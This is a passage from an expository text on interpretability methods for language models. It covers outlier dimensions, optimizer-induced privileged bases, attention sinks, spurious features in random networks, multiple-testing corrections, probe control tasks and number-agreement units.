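Most embedding dimensions have values of similar size, but a few are far larger, and these distort the standard way of comparing activation vectors. Cosine similarity divides the inner product of two vectors by the product of their lengths:

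$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

Suppose two vectors both have the value 30 in one coordinate, while their other 767 coordinates are unrelated random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The shared coordinate adds 30 × 30 = 900 to the inner product. The others add roughly nothing, because positive and negative products cancel. Each vector's squared length is about 900 + 767 = 1,667, so the cosine similarity is about 900/1,667, or 0.54, compared with about zero without the shared coordinate.

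Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that a few dimensions can account for most of the average similarity between token embeddings. They measured each dimension's contribution across 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In the last layer of GPT-2, the average similarity was 0.885, and three dimensions accounted for 97% of it. In layer 11 of BERT, one dimension accounted for 88%. In XLNet, another transformer of the same size, one dimension accounted for more than 99% in two of the late layers. In Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector, the largest share for any dimension was 3%.

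The large dimensions in these models vary between tokens, so they can change which pairs are most alike. A large dimension with the same value for every token would only raise all similarities. Timkey and van Schijndel removed the dominant dimensions and checked how well the remaining ones predicted the original similarities. The remaining dimensions explained only 5% of the variance in layer 11 of BERT with one dimension removed, and 23% in the last layer of GPT-2 with three removed. The dominant dimensions respond mainly to periods and to the first position in the input, so two tokens may get a high similarity score because both came first.

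Earlier studies had used cosine similarity to compare models with human judgments of which words are alike, and had concluded that the last layers lose much of a word's meaning. But their similarity scores depended mostly on one to five of the 768 dimensions. Timkey and van Schijndel standardized the vectors by subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The late layers then matched human judgments at least as well as the middle ones did.

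A dimension can dominate similarity without mattering most to the model's output. Timkey and van Schijndel set single dimensions to zero in one of the last four layers and measured how much the predictions changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dominant dimensions made almost no difference.

### Removing the largest dimensions from every layer

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *BERT Busters*. Each BERT layer ends with a normalization step that multiplies every dimension by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. The researchers looked for dimensions in which both numbers were unusually far from the average in at least half the layers. BERT-base has two, 308 and 381. They set the scale and shift of both dimensions to zero in all 12 layers, which changes 48 numbers, fewer than one in a million of the model's weights.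 BERT's error in predicting hidden words (its cross-entropy loss) rose from 2.30 to 4.53. Doing the same to random pairs of other dimensions raised it to only 2.31 on average. In RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, removing two such dimensions raised the loss from 1.99 to 7.85.

The two studies' results are compatible because Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed a dimension at one late layer, while Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed it at every layer. When Kovaleva and colleagues restricted the change to BERT's last layer, the model kept working. In XLNet, which both studies covered, the dominant dimension barely mattered at the final layer, but disabling two dimensions throughout the model raised the loss from 5.2 to 8.4. "Dimension 308" can thus refer to two different units of analysis, either one number at one layer or the same coordinate at every layer. GPT-2 was more robust. In its 770-million-parameter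 version, disabling the most damaging dimension raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, though disabling six at once was catastrophic.

It is harder to say what these dimensions do. After Kovaleva and colleagues had trained BERT further on particular tasks, removing dimension 308 lowered its score by 23 points on a test of sentence similarity but only 2 on a test of grammatical acceptability. Removing dimension 381 lowered the similarity score by 4 points and the grammar score by 22. These results don't establish that 381 is a grammar dimension, because removing a dimension sets it to zero, a very abnormal value for one that is usually large, and later normalization steps spread the disturbance to all the other dimensions.

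There is also direct evidence against such a label. Removing both dimensions before the task training instead of after it lowered BERT's score by at most 2.9 points on any task, so BERT could learn the tasks almost as well without them. The damage from removing them after training shows that the trained network had adapted to these dimensions being large, not that they held knowledge it couldn't keep elsewhere.

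### Why the optimizer favors some coordinates

In theory, a large feature should not end up in a single coordinate. If its direction were random, a feature of strength 30 would add only about 1.1 (30/√768) to each of 768 coordinates. In a 2023 paper on privileged bases, Elhage and colleagues investigated why large features end up in single coordinates anyway.

They measured the problem with kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance. It is 3 for a normal distribution and much higher when a few values are extreme. The vector in the cosine example, with one coordinate at 30 and 767 ordinary ones, has a kurtosis of about 224. Across the coordinates of the residual stream in a 200-million-parameter model, kurtosis was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

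The researchers then tested possible causes. The large values still appeared in a model with the simpler normalization, which treats all coordinates alike. To test whether rounding in the computer's arithmetic was responsible, they trained a model in which a fixed random rotation separated the coordinates of the residual stream from those in which the layers did their computing. This model learned just as well, and it had unusually large values in the layers' coordinates but not in those of the residual stream. The result suggested that the cause was something in training that depends on how the weights are stored. The strongest remaining candidate was the optimizer, which adjusts the weights.

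Most language models have used an optimizer called Adam. It changes weight $i$ by roughly

$$-\eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i}},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $m_i$ is a running average of the weight's gradient (the direction and rate at which the error changes with that weight), and $v_i$ is a running average of the squared gradient. Because Adam divides separately for each weight, its steps depend on the choice of coordinates. Suppose the gradient is (1, 0). Adam's first step then has length $\eta$ along the first axis. Rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees and the same gradient becomes (0.71, 0.71). Adam now moves by $\eta$ along both axes, so the step is 41% longer. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes steps proportional to the gradient, would move equally far in either case.

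Elhage and colleagues only tentatively attributed the effect to Adam. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested this directly by training the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD, although SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is strong evidence that Adam is the cause in a small model, but Caples and Neuhaus leave open exactly how its steps push features onto single coordinates.

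In larger models, replacing Adam is not enough to remove extreme values. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, wanted to remove them because they cause large rounding errors when engineers store a model's numbers with few bits. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Excess kurtosis was 1,819 with Adam, 1,575 with another optimizer, Muon, for everything except the embeddings, and 361 with Muon throughout. It fell to 0.04 only when they also gave the normalization step one scale for all dimensions and added a matrix that spreads out the embeddings' values. A model they trained this way on a trillion tokens stayed free of outliers, and training took only 2% longer.

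So Adam is one cause, and a separate learned scale for each dimension seems to be another. This fits the earlier experiment, where the large values remained after Elhage and colleagues changed the normalization but kept Adam. Engineers may not have to replace Adam if they penalize extreme values directly. *TWEO*, a 2026 method, does this with an extra term in the training objective and reduces peak values from over 10,000 to under 20.

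### Massive activations and attention sinks

The optimizer helps explain why large values concentrate in single coordinates, but not what produces the values. The most extreme values in current language models, called massive activations, occur in a few dimensions and only at a few tokens, usually the first token or punctuation. This matches the sensitivity to periods and first positions that Timkey and van Schijndel noticed in older models.

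Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how massive activations form in the Llama and Qwen families of models. One or two early sublayers, mainly MLPs, write enormous values into the residual stream. The values stay there through the middle layers because each layer only adds to the stream, and sublayers near the end cancel them by adding the opposite. For an affected dimension $k$, the early MLP's output is approximately

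$$\lambda_k\,(s \cdot h)^2,$$

where $h$ is the normalized input, $s$ is a trigger direction and $\lambda_k$ is a very large number. Nearly the same $s$ applies to every affected dimension, so they all become large together and in fixed proportions. Almost any token sets this off if it comes first. In Llama 2 7B, 99.65% of the vocabulary does.

When the next layer normalizes such a vector, it divides by a length that comes almost entirely from the few huge dimensions. The other dimensions shrink to almost nothing, so the attention heads receive nearly the same input whatever the first token is. A head's attention weights must add up to one, even when no earlier token is relevant. Many heads put the surplus weight on the first token, which is a convenient target because its vector is nearly constant. Researchers call this an attention sink.

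A massive activation therefore has a function, but looking for a concept in the token's text would not reveal it. A single dimension is also not the natural unit here, because Sun and colleagues explain massive activations using a trigger direction and a group of dimensions that change together.

Massive activations are one way for a network to produce attention sinks, but networks trained differently can produce sinks without them. Sun and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model with different kinds of normalization. With the usual kind, the peak activation was 3,818, and 46% of attention heads and positions counted as sinks by their measure. Adding another normalization step after each sublayer lowered the peak to 520, left the sink figure almost unchanged at 45%, and slightly improved predictions. A different replacement for the usual normalization lowered the peak to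 153 and raised the sink figure to 61%. Park and colleagues also found sinks in their outlier-free model.

Large dimensions in the last layer seem to have a different function. According to *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026), they can help a model predict frequent tokens. This effect is again a general bias rather than a concept in the usual sense.

### Deleting half of a text embedding

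Most dimensions are not outliers, and many of them seem dispensable in text embeddings. A text embedding is a single vector that represents a whole passage. Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, tested six models on 26 search and classification tasks. Deleting a random half of the dimensions lowered performance by less than 10%, and the choice of half made little difference. Deleting the outlier dimensions did no more harm than deleting others in five models, and slightly improved performance in the sixth.

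One would expect this if the information were spread across many dimensions. The inner product of two vectors is a sum over hundreds of dimensions, and a random half of the terms gives a good estimate of the total unless a few terms dominate it.

Takeshita and colleagues offer a different explanation. They removed dimensions one at a time and found many "degrading dimensions", whose removal improved performance. One model had 430 of them out of 1,024. But the changes were tiny, at most a few ten-thousandths on a score of about 0.714, and if a dimension's true effect were close to zero, removing it would be about as likely to help as to hurt. Removing all the degrading dimensions together improved some models' search results, which is stronger evidence. Even so, showing that a particular dimension is harmful would require testing it on tasks that weren't used to select it.

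How many dimensions a model can lose without much harm also depends on the task. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, found that two models classified texts almost as well with only 8 dimensions, but that removing dimensions harmed search more. Text generation can be far more sensitive. When Takeshita and colleagues deleted half of the final vector in Llama 3.1 8B, its accuracy fell from 68% to about 58% on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but from 76% to about 1% on grade-school mathematics problems. Solving such a problem takes many tokens, and one wrong token can cause errors in those that follow.

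### Claims that one dimension can support

Claims about size and effect in a particular trained model are the easiest to defend. Kovaleva and colleagues showed that dimensions 308 and 381 matter in their copy of BERT by comparing them with a thousand random pairs. Those dimension numbers apply only to that copy, since they found the outliers in different positions in another published copy of BERT-base.

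A claim that a dimension represents a concept needs much more support. The pattern should hold in several kinds of text, as Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend, but dimension 221's did not. The pattern should also extend beyond the ten highest-scoring sentences and be clearer than the patterns for random directions. Setting the dimension to another value in its normal range should affect how the model handles that concept.

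Negative claims need care too, since the same information may be in other dimensions or in a combination of several.

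## Meaningful-looking units in networks with random weights

Researchers can run a method on an untrained network to measure how often it finds concepts that the network has not learned. An untrained network's weights are random, so it cannot contain a learned detector for song titles or plural nouns. If the method still finds one, the cause must be chance, the input text or the method itself. A spurious unit is one that seems to represent a concept only for one of these reasons.

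### Sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this check on sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained autoencoders on the residual stream of five versions of each model:

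- the trained model;
- a model with random weights that have the same mean and variance as the trained ones;
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings left in place;
- the model as it was before its first training step;
- a control, in which the trained model receives a new random vector for every token instead of the token's embedding.

In the control, the word "black" has a different vector each time it occurs, so no learned feature can respond to it consistently.

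Each autoencoder had 64 times as many learned features as the stream has dimensions, too many for people to examine, so Heap and colleagues used a standard automatic score. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, generates an explanation of a feature from texts that activate it. Given texts with certain words marked, the model then predicts from the explanation alone whether the marks show where the feature was active. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

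In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. The paper also reports scores for a small sample of individual features. In layers 0 to 20 of that model, these scores average 0.90 for the trained version, 0.83 for the version with random weights and trained embeddings, and 0.50 for the control. The randomized versions did worse in the smallest models.

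The features of the random networks were mostly simple. One in layer 16 responded to the word "record" and scored 0.969. The trained model also had simple features, such as one for "black", but it had more general ones too, such as one for house numbers in European addresses. Heap and colleagues measured this difference by how widely a feature's activation is spread over different tokens. The spread increased with depth in the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and still matched their explanations.

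A poor explanation can still get a high score. For one feature of a random network, all five printed examples are words like "daunted", "vaunted" and "haunted". The automatic explanation was that the feature responds to the letters "ol", and it scored 0.926.

Random networks can have readable features because random weights scramble the input without erasing it. Suppose an embedding $x$ is a sum of a few feature directions, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. A layer that multiplies $x$ by a random matrix $W$ produces

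$$Wx = (WD)z.$$

The same few entries of $z$ are active and only their directions change, so an autoencoder can recover them. This argument is not exact for real layers, which also apply nonlinear functions. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that a random MLP may even make its input look sparser. They did not determine how much each effect contributes in transformers.

They conclude only that a high average score does not prove that an autoencoder has found something the network learned to compute. They do not claim that autoencoders find no more in trained models than in random ones, and they cite an earlier study of chess-playing transformers in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from the trained networks.

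Another approach is to randomize the autoencoder instead of the network. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders with part of their weights frozen at random values reconstructed activations only modestly worse than fully trained ones. A version that allowed small adjustments to the random directions did about as well as the fully trained autoencoders, and sometimes better. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a particular learned feature is a real part of the network.

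Not every method fails such a check. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a search for features in a transformer's raw embedding dimensions, with the same search on untrained models as a control. None of the 175 features reached the required score in untrained versions of Qwen 3.5 4B and Gemma 3 4B, but 11 did in an untrained Mistral 7B. Scores in the untrained models still averaged 0.60 to 0.68 instead of 0.5, because tokens with similar embeddings remain somewhat similar after passing through random layers.

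### A statistical test against random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose signals appeared to predict the emotional content of the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has similar problems and that researchers should treat their explanations as statistical estimates, state how uncertain they are, and test them against explicit alternatives.

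The test it proposes compares a trained network with many randomized copies. A researcher applies a method to the trained network and records a result $T_{\text{obs}}$, such as a probe's accuracy. The researcher then randomizes the weights $B$ times, applies the same method to each copy, and calculates

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

The numerator is the number of random networks that did at least as well as the trained one, plus one. If none of 100 random networks matches the trained network, $\hat p$ is 1/101, or about 0.01. If ten of them do, it is 11/101, or about 0.11, which is not significant at the usual 5% level.

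The paper tries this on BERT with 1,000 sentences from film reviews. For each layer, a linear probe classified sentences as positive or negative using the average of the activations at all tokens. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but no layer's accuracy was statistically distinguishable from that of the same layer in the random copies. This is plausible because the random vector for "awful" is the same every time, so a probe can learn that it occurs in negative reviews.

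With probes for parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. A third experiment tested whether Pythia's 160-million-parameter model represents the location of places. A linear probe on the trained embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude. In the randomized copies, which kept those embeddings, it explained about 38% after all the random layers. The final layers of the trained model did clearly better than the random ones. So the model improves its representation of location as it processes a name, but much of what a probe finds was already in the embeddings.

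This probe could not establish that BERT's layers add information about sentiment beyond what the words themselves reveal, although the later layers did show a trend in that direction. These results do not show that BERT lacks information about sentiment. A comparison with guessing is the way to test whether that information is present at all, since comparing with random networks measures only what training contributed.

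The paper lists other baselines for other questions, including partly trained networks, shuffled labels and random rotations of a layer. A rotation is useful for testing single dimensions, as it was in AlexNet. It would be of little use for testing an ordinary linear probe of the whole layer, because rotating the probe's weights in the same way cancels the effect.

### Chance matches among 9,216 dimensions

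The dead salmon appeared to show brain activity because the analysis tested many places in its brain without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces the mistake with a BERT model with random weights and 300 film-review sentences. Many combinations of layer and principal component appear to correlate with sentiment.

For single dimensions the arithmetic is straightforward. BERT-base's 12 layers of 768 dimensions make 9,216 candidates. Suppose a researcher labels 100 sentences as positive or negative and tests every dimension for a correlation with the labels. Suppose also that all the dimensions are independent and none is related to sentiment. At the 1% level, the expected number of false matches is

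$$9{,}216 \times 0.01 \approx 92.$$

With 100 sentences, chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.10, so any correlation stronger than about 0.26 is significant at the 1% level. Among 9,216 dimensions, the strongest correlation will typically be about 0.39. Someone who saw only that dimension could easily believe that it detects sentiment.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false match at 5%, each dimension has to pass at a significance level of 0.05/9,216, or about 0.000005. This raises the required correlation to about 0.44, so the researcher will probably miss a dimension whose true correlation is 0.3. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict because it limits the expected share of false matches among the reported matches.

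More data makes chance correlations weaker but doesn't reduce the number that pass an uncorrected significance test. With 10,000 sentences, the strongest chance correlation would be only about 0.04, but about 92 dimensions would still pass at the 1% level.

Real dimensions are not independent, because each layer adds to the same residual stream. The expected number of false matches is still 92, but they tend to occur together. If dimension 300 matches by chance in layer 5, it is likely to match in layer 6 too. A researcher might take the second match as confirmation of the first, although both come from the same coincidence in the same 100 sentences.

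### How a whole layer can fit any labels

Testing a whole layer as one unit reduces the number of tests to 12 but makes each test far more flexible. If three points in a plane do not lie on one line and each is colored red or blue, a straight line can always separate the red points from the blue ones. With four points, some colorings make this impossible.

The same rule holds in higher dimensions. A linear probe of a 768-dimensional layer has 768 weights and an offset, so it can fit any labeling of up to 769 points in general position, meaning that no point lies in the flat space through some of the others unless there are too many points to avoid it. For 100 sentences, the probe has to satisfy

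$$w \cdot x_i + b = y_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, 100,$$

which is 100 equations with 769 unknowns. A solution exists even if the labels $y_i$ come from coin tosses. Even with 1,538 sentences, a probe of this kind can separate half of all possible labelings. Perfect accuracy on the sentences used for training is therefore no evidence at all. On new sentences with coin-toss labels, the probe would be right about half the time.

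Testing on new sentences is essential, but it does not exclude memorization, because new sentences mostly contain old words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorize. Their real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 and kept it the same in all contexts. "Dog" might always get the label for adverbs. A probe can succeed at this only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

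$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}.$$

They tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model that is not a transformer. On its first layer, a linear probe was right 97.2% of the time on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Its slightly higher accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo, since the probe could learn arbitrary labels almost as well. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units lowered control accuracy to 80.6% with almost no loss on the real task.

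The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 points. Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognize from the first layer, which would help with both tasks.

Selectivity is hard to interpret because it depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, which made it look the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation cannot help a probe learn random labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly one can encode the labels using the representation, which penalizes probes that need a lot of memorized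 detail.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents control tasks as the baseline for probes, but researchers have to adapt them to the shortcuts available in each case. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by recognizing the position. One control therefore gives all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 main probes did better than the second control, so they had detected more than position.

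### Fitting an algorithm to a random network

Interventions go further than probes, but a flexible method can mislead there too.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies causal abstraction, which tests whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. In one task, the network completes sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names, including the answer, appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Here the order is ABBA, because the names are Juana, Kristi, Kristi and then the answer, Juana.

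To test the algorithm, the researchers run the network on two sentences with different orders, take the part of a layer that supposedly holds the variable in one run, and patch it into the other. If the network works like the algorithm, its answer should change as the algorithm predicts. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which it does.

Because the variable may not be stored in particular dimensions, researchers first transform the layer's activations $h$ with an invertible function $\varphi$. They swap some coordinates of $\varphi(h)$ between the runs, then apply $\varphi^{-1}$ to turn the result back into activations. The swapped units are single dimensions if $\varphi$ leaves $h$ unchanged, and directions if $\varphi$ is a rotation. Sutter and colleagues also use invertible neural networks as $\varphi$, which can combine all the layer's dimensions nonlinearly.

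They proved that with no limit on $\varphi$, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it, under four further conditions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- every layer keeps different inputs distinct;
- in every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough layers and neurons, in a suitable order, for the algorithm's steps.

The layer still contains the whole input, so the transformation $\varphi$ can extract whatever the algorithm needs. After the swap, $\varphi^{-1}$ can map the result to an activation vector that leads to the required answer. The researcher then credits the network with computation that the transformation performs.

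The theorem applies only to networks that solve the task, but in experiments with a powerful $\varphi$, Pythia models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the sentence task, although they could not do it. A small random network reached over 80% on a different task, deciding whether two pairs of vectors were both equal or both unequal. When $\varphi$ was limited to rotations, accuracy on the sentence task rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. This suggests that linear methods are more trustworthy, though Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify preferring them. Linear methods can also mislead, because patching a subspace can activate a pathway that the network does not normally use.

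The powerful transformation failed when the test sentences contained names that had not occurred in training. It had apparently learned how to produce particular names, not a general way to change the variable. Holding out a random tenth of the sentences would not have revealed this, because the same names would have occurred in both the training and test sentences.

### Several perfect explanations of one network

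A trained network creates a different problem, since several explanations can pass the same test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to search exhaustively.

They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly on their own, and found 85. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates such as AND and OR, and found about 536 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched them. This gave 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

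As the width of the hidden layers increased from 2 to 5 neurons, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Networks that had to learn several logic gates at once had fewer, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these networks are very different from large language models, on which nobody can run a complete search. But they also found 3,209 circuits in the last few layers of a network that was larger than the logic-gate networks and distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

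Some of these explanations may differ only trivially, for instance by including a neuron that does nothing. But others conflict, and choosing the simplest does not always leave only one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which an input $X$, either 0 or 1, is copied to two units, $A$ and $B$, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit with only $A$ and a circuit with only $B$ both reproduce the output perfectly, and they are equally simple.

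An additional intervention, setting $A$ to 1 while $X$ is 0, rules out the explanation that contains only $B$, because that explanation predicts 0 and the real network outputs 1. The corresponding test on $B$ rules out the explanation that contains only $A$, so the correct explanation has both units. In a large network, researchers do not know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations.

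### Safeguards against spurious units

Each safeguard excludes a particular kind of error, so the right combination depends on the unit and the claim.

| Safeguard | What it rules out | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | Patterns specific to the examples used to find them | The new data may share a shortcut, such as the same names |
| Correction for multiple tests | Matches that arise only because there were many candidates | The unit may track something else that goes with the concept |
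| Control task | Accuracy that a probe could get by memorizing words or positions | The network may not use the information |
| Random-weight baseline | Results that the input and architecture produce without training | Training may have added information that the network does not use |
| Random-direction baseline | Patterns that most directions would show equally well | Another direction may still be a better unit |
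| Intervention | Information that has no effect on the output | Other units may do the same job, or the method may create the effect |

For single dimensions and neurons, the most important checks are correcting for multiple tests and comparing the results with those for random directions. Held-out data should also include other kinds of text, because a dimension's apparent meaning can change with the dataset. For whole layers, it is more important to use control tasks, compare the results with those from networks with random weights, and limit the flexibility of the probe or transformation.

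*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies several of these checks to an even smaller unit, the single weight. It scores each proposed explanation again on ten new slices of text and accepts it only if the average score is high and clearly above what uninterpretable weights would produce. It also measures each weight's causal effect on the model's predictions. In models trained to have few nonzero weights, about a quarter of the weights with large effects passed.

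Negative results from interventions also need checking. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that ablating a single direction does not test whether a network needs the information in that direction. A researcher can look for remaining copies of the information by training a new probe after the ablation.

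## Finding grammatical number in single neurons and in whole layers

English verbs agree with their subjects in number, so we write "the boy greets" but "the boys greet". In "The boys near the car greet the guy", the singular noun "car" comes just before the verb, but a model predicting the verb must match it to the plural subject, "boys". Researchers have looked for this ability in units ranging from single neurons to stacks of layers. It is easy to measure by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the two verb forms.

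### Two cells that remember the subject

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied an LSTM (long short-term memory) network, an older design than the transformer. It reads one word at a time and carries information forward in memory cells. This one had two layers of 650 cells and had learned to predict the next word in Wikipedia text. At word $t$, each cell updates its content $C$ by

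$$C_t = f_t\,C_{t-1} + i_t\,\tilde{C}_t,$$

where $\tilde{C}_t$ is a candidate for the new content and the gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ lie between 0 and 1. If the forget gate $f_t$ is 1 and the input gate $i_t$ is 0, the cell keeps its old content exactly. Every cell has its own gates, so mixing the cells would change what the network computes. The cells are therefore a privileged basis, like neurons with a ReLU.

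Lakretz and colleagues set each of the 1,300 cells to zero in turn and counted how often the network still gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. Zeroing cells 776 and 988, both in the second layer, had by far the largest effects.

| Words before the verb | Full network | Without cell 776 | Without cell 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys near the car | 92.0% | 48.0% | little change |
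| The boys near the cars | 99.0% | 78.3% | little change |
| The boy near the cars | 87.2% | little change | 54.2% |
| The boy near the car | 99.2% | little change | little change |

Cell 776 matters only after plural subjects and cell 988 only after singular ones. When the two nouns differ in number, removing the relevant cell lowers accuracy to near chance level. Some drops among the 1,300 cells could be random, but with 600 sentences of each kind, random variation is only a point or two. The main findings also held in networks trained from other random starting weights.

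The choice of test sentences also mattered. On sentences from a natural corpus, removing cell 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, while removing cell 988 had no comparable effect. A researcher who tested only natural sentences would probably have missed cell 988, the singular cell.

To find out what controls when the two cells store a number, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear model to predict, from all the cells, how deeply nested the sentence structure is at each word. One of the cells with a large weight in that model, 1150, becomes active at the subject, stays active until the subject's verb and then drops abruptly, even when a relative clause with its own verb comes in between. Its connections to the number cells, 776 and 988, are exceptionally strong, and they push the forget gates toward 1 and the input gates toward 0. While cell 1150 is active, the number cells therefore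 keep the subject's number, and later nouns don't overwrite it. This explains much more than the ablation alone, which showed only that the two number cells were necessary.

The network also stores number in a more distributed way. Removing any one cell did not harm performance on simple sentences such as "The boy greets the guy". Lakretz and colleagues therefore trained a probe on all the cells except 776 and 988 to read the subject's number when the subject appears, then applied it to later words. The probe worked until the second noun. If that noun differed in number from the subject, the probe began to misidentify the subject's number, because these cells encode the number of the most recent noun. Ten of them have output connections that favor singular or plural verbs, and removing all ten harmed performance on simple sentences more than removing random groups of ten.

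So a probe of the whole network at the subject would easily detect grammatical number, but it could be relying on either the two cells that preserve it or the many that soon overwrite it.

### An order of processing in BERT's layers

A model that chooses a verb form must also work out which noun is the subject. Older language software did this in a fixed sequence, labeling parts of speech first, then grammatical structure, and later aspects of meaning. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) looked for the same sequence in BERT, using whole layers as the unit of analysis.

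They used eight labeling tasks. For each task they trained a series of probes, the first of which received only the token embeddings. Probe $P^{(\ell)}$ received a weighted mixture of the embeddings and all layers up to $\ell$. The gain from layer $\ell$ is

$$\Delta^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{Score}(P^{(\ell)}) - \mathrm{Score}(P^{(\ell-1)}),$$

and the task's "expected layer" is the average layer number, weighted by these gains:

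$$\bar{E} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,\Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta^{(\ell)}}.$$

Parts of speech came earliest, followed by phrases, grammatical relations such as "subject of", semantic roles (who did what to whom), and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). The order was about the same in the 24-layer and 12-layer versions of BERT.

The expected layer can be one that adds nothing to a probe's performance. If a probe gains 0.20 at layer 2 and 0.10 at layer 8, the expected layer is (2 × 0.20 + 8 × 0.10)/0.30 = 4, although layer 4 added nothing. Tenney and colleagues found something similar in their data. Most of the gains came in the first seven of the 24 layers, because shallow clues are enough for many examples, while harder examples needed many more layers. When a probe had access to every layer, its weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20.

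Individual sentences did not always follow the average order either. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first label "toronto" as a place and later as an organization, the sports team. Tenney and colleagues place this change in layers 3 to 7. The probes already label Toronto as the one getting "smoked" by layer 2 or 3, so the semantic role comes before the type of name, the reverse of the average order.

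Averaging can also create an order that does not hold for comparable examples. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the measurements but disputed their interpretation. They suspected that the distance between words mattered as much as the type of task. Suppose BERT resolves grammatical relations at layer 2 when the words are close together and at layer 5 when they are far apart, and identifies types of names at layer 3 when the names are short and at layer 6 when they are long. Grammatical relations then come first at either distance. But if the test data contain only distant grammatical relations and short names, the averages are 5 and 3, and names seem to come first.

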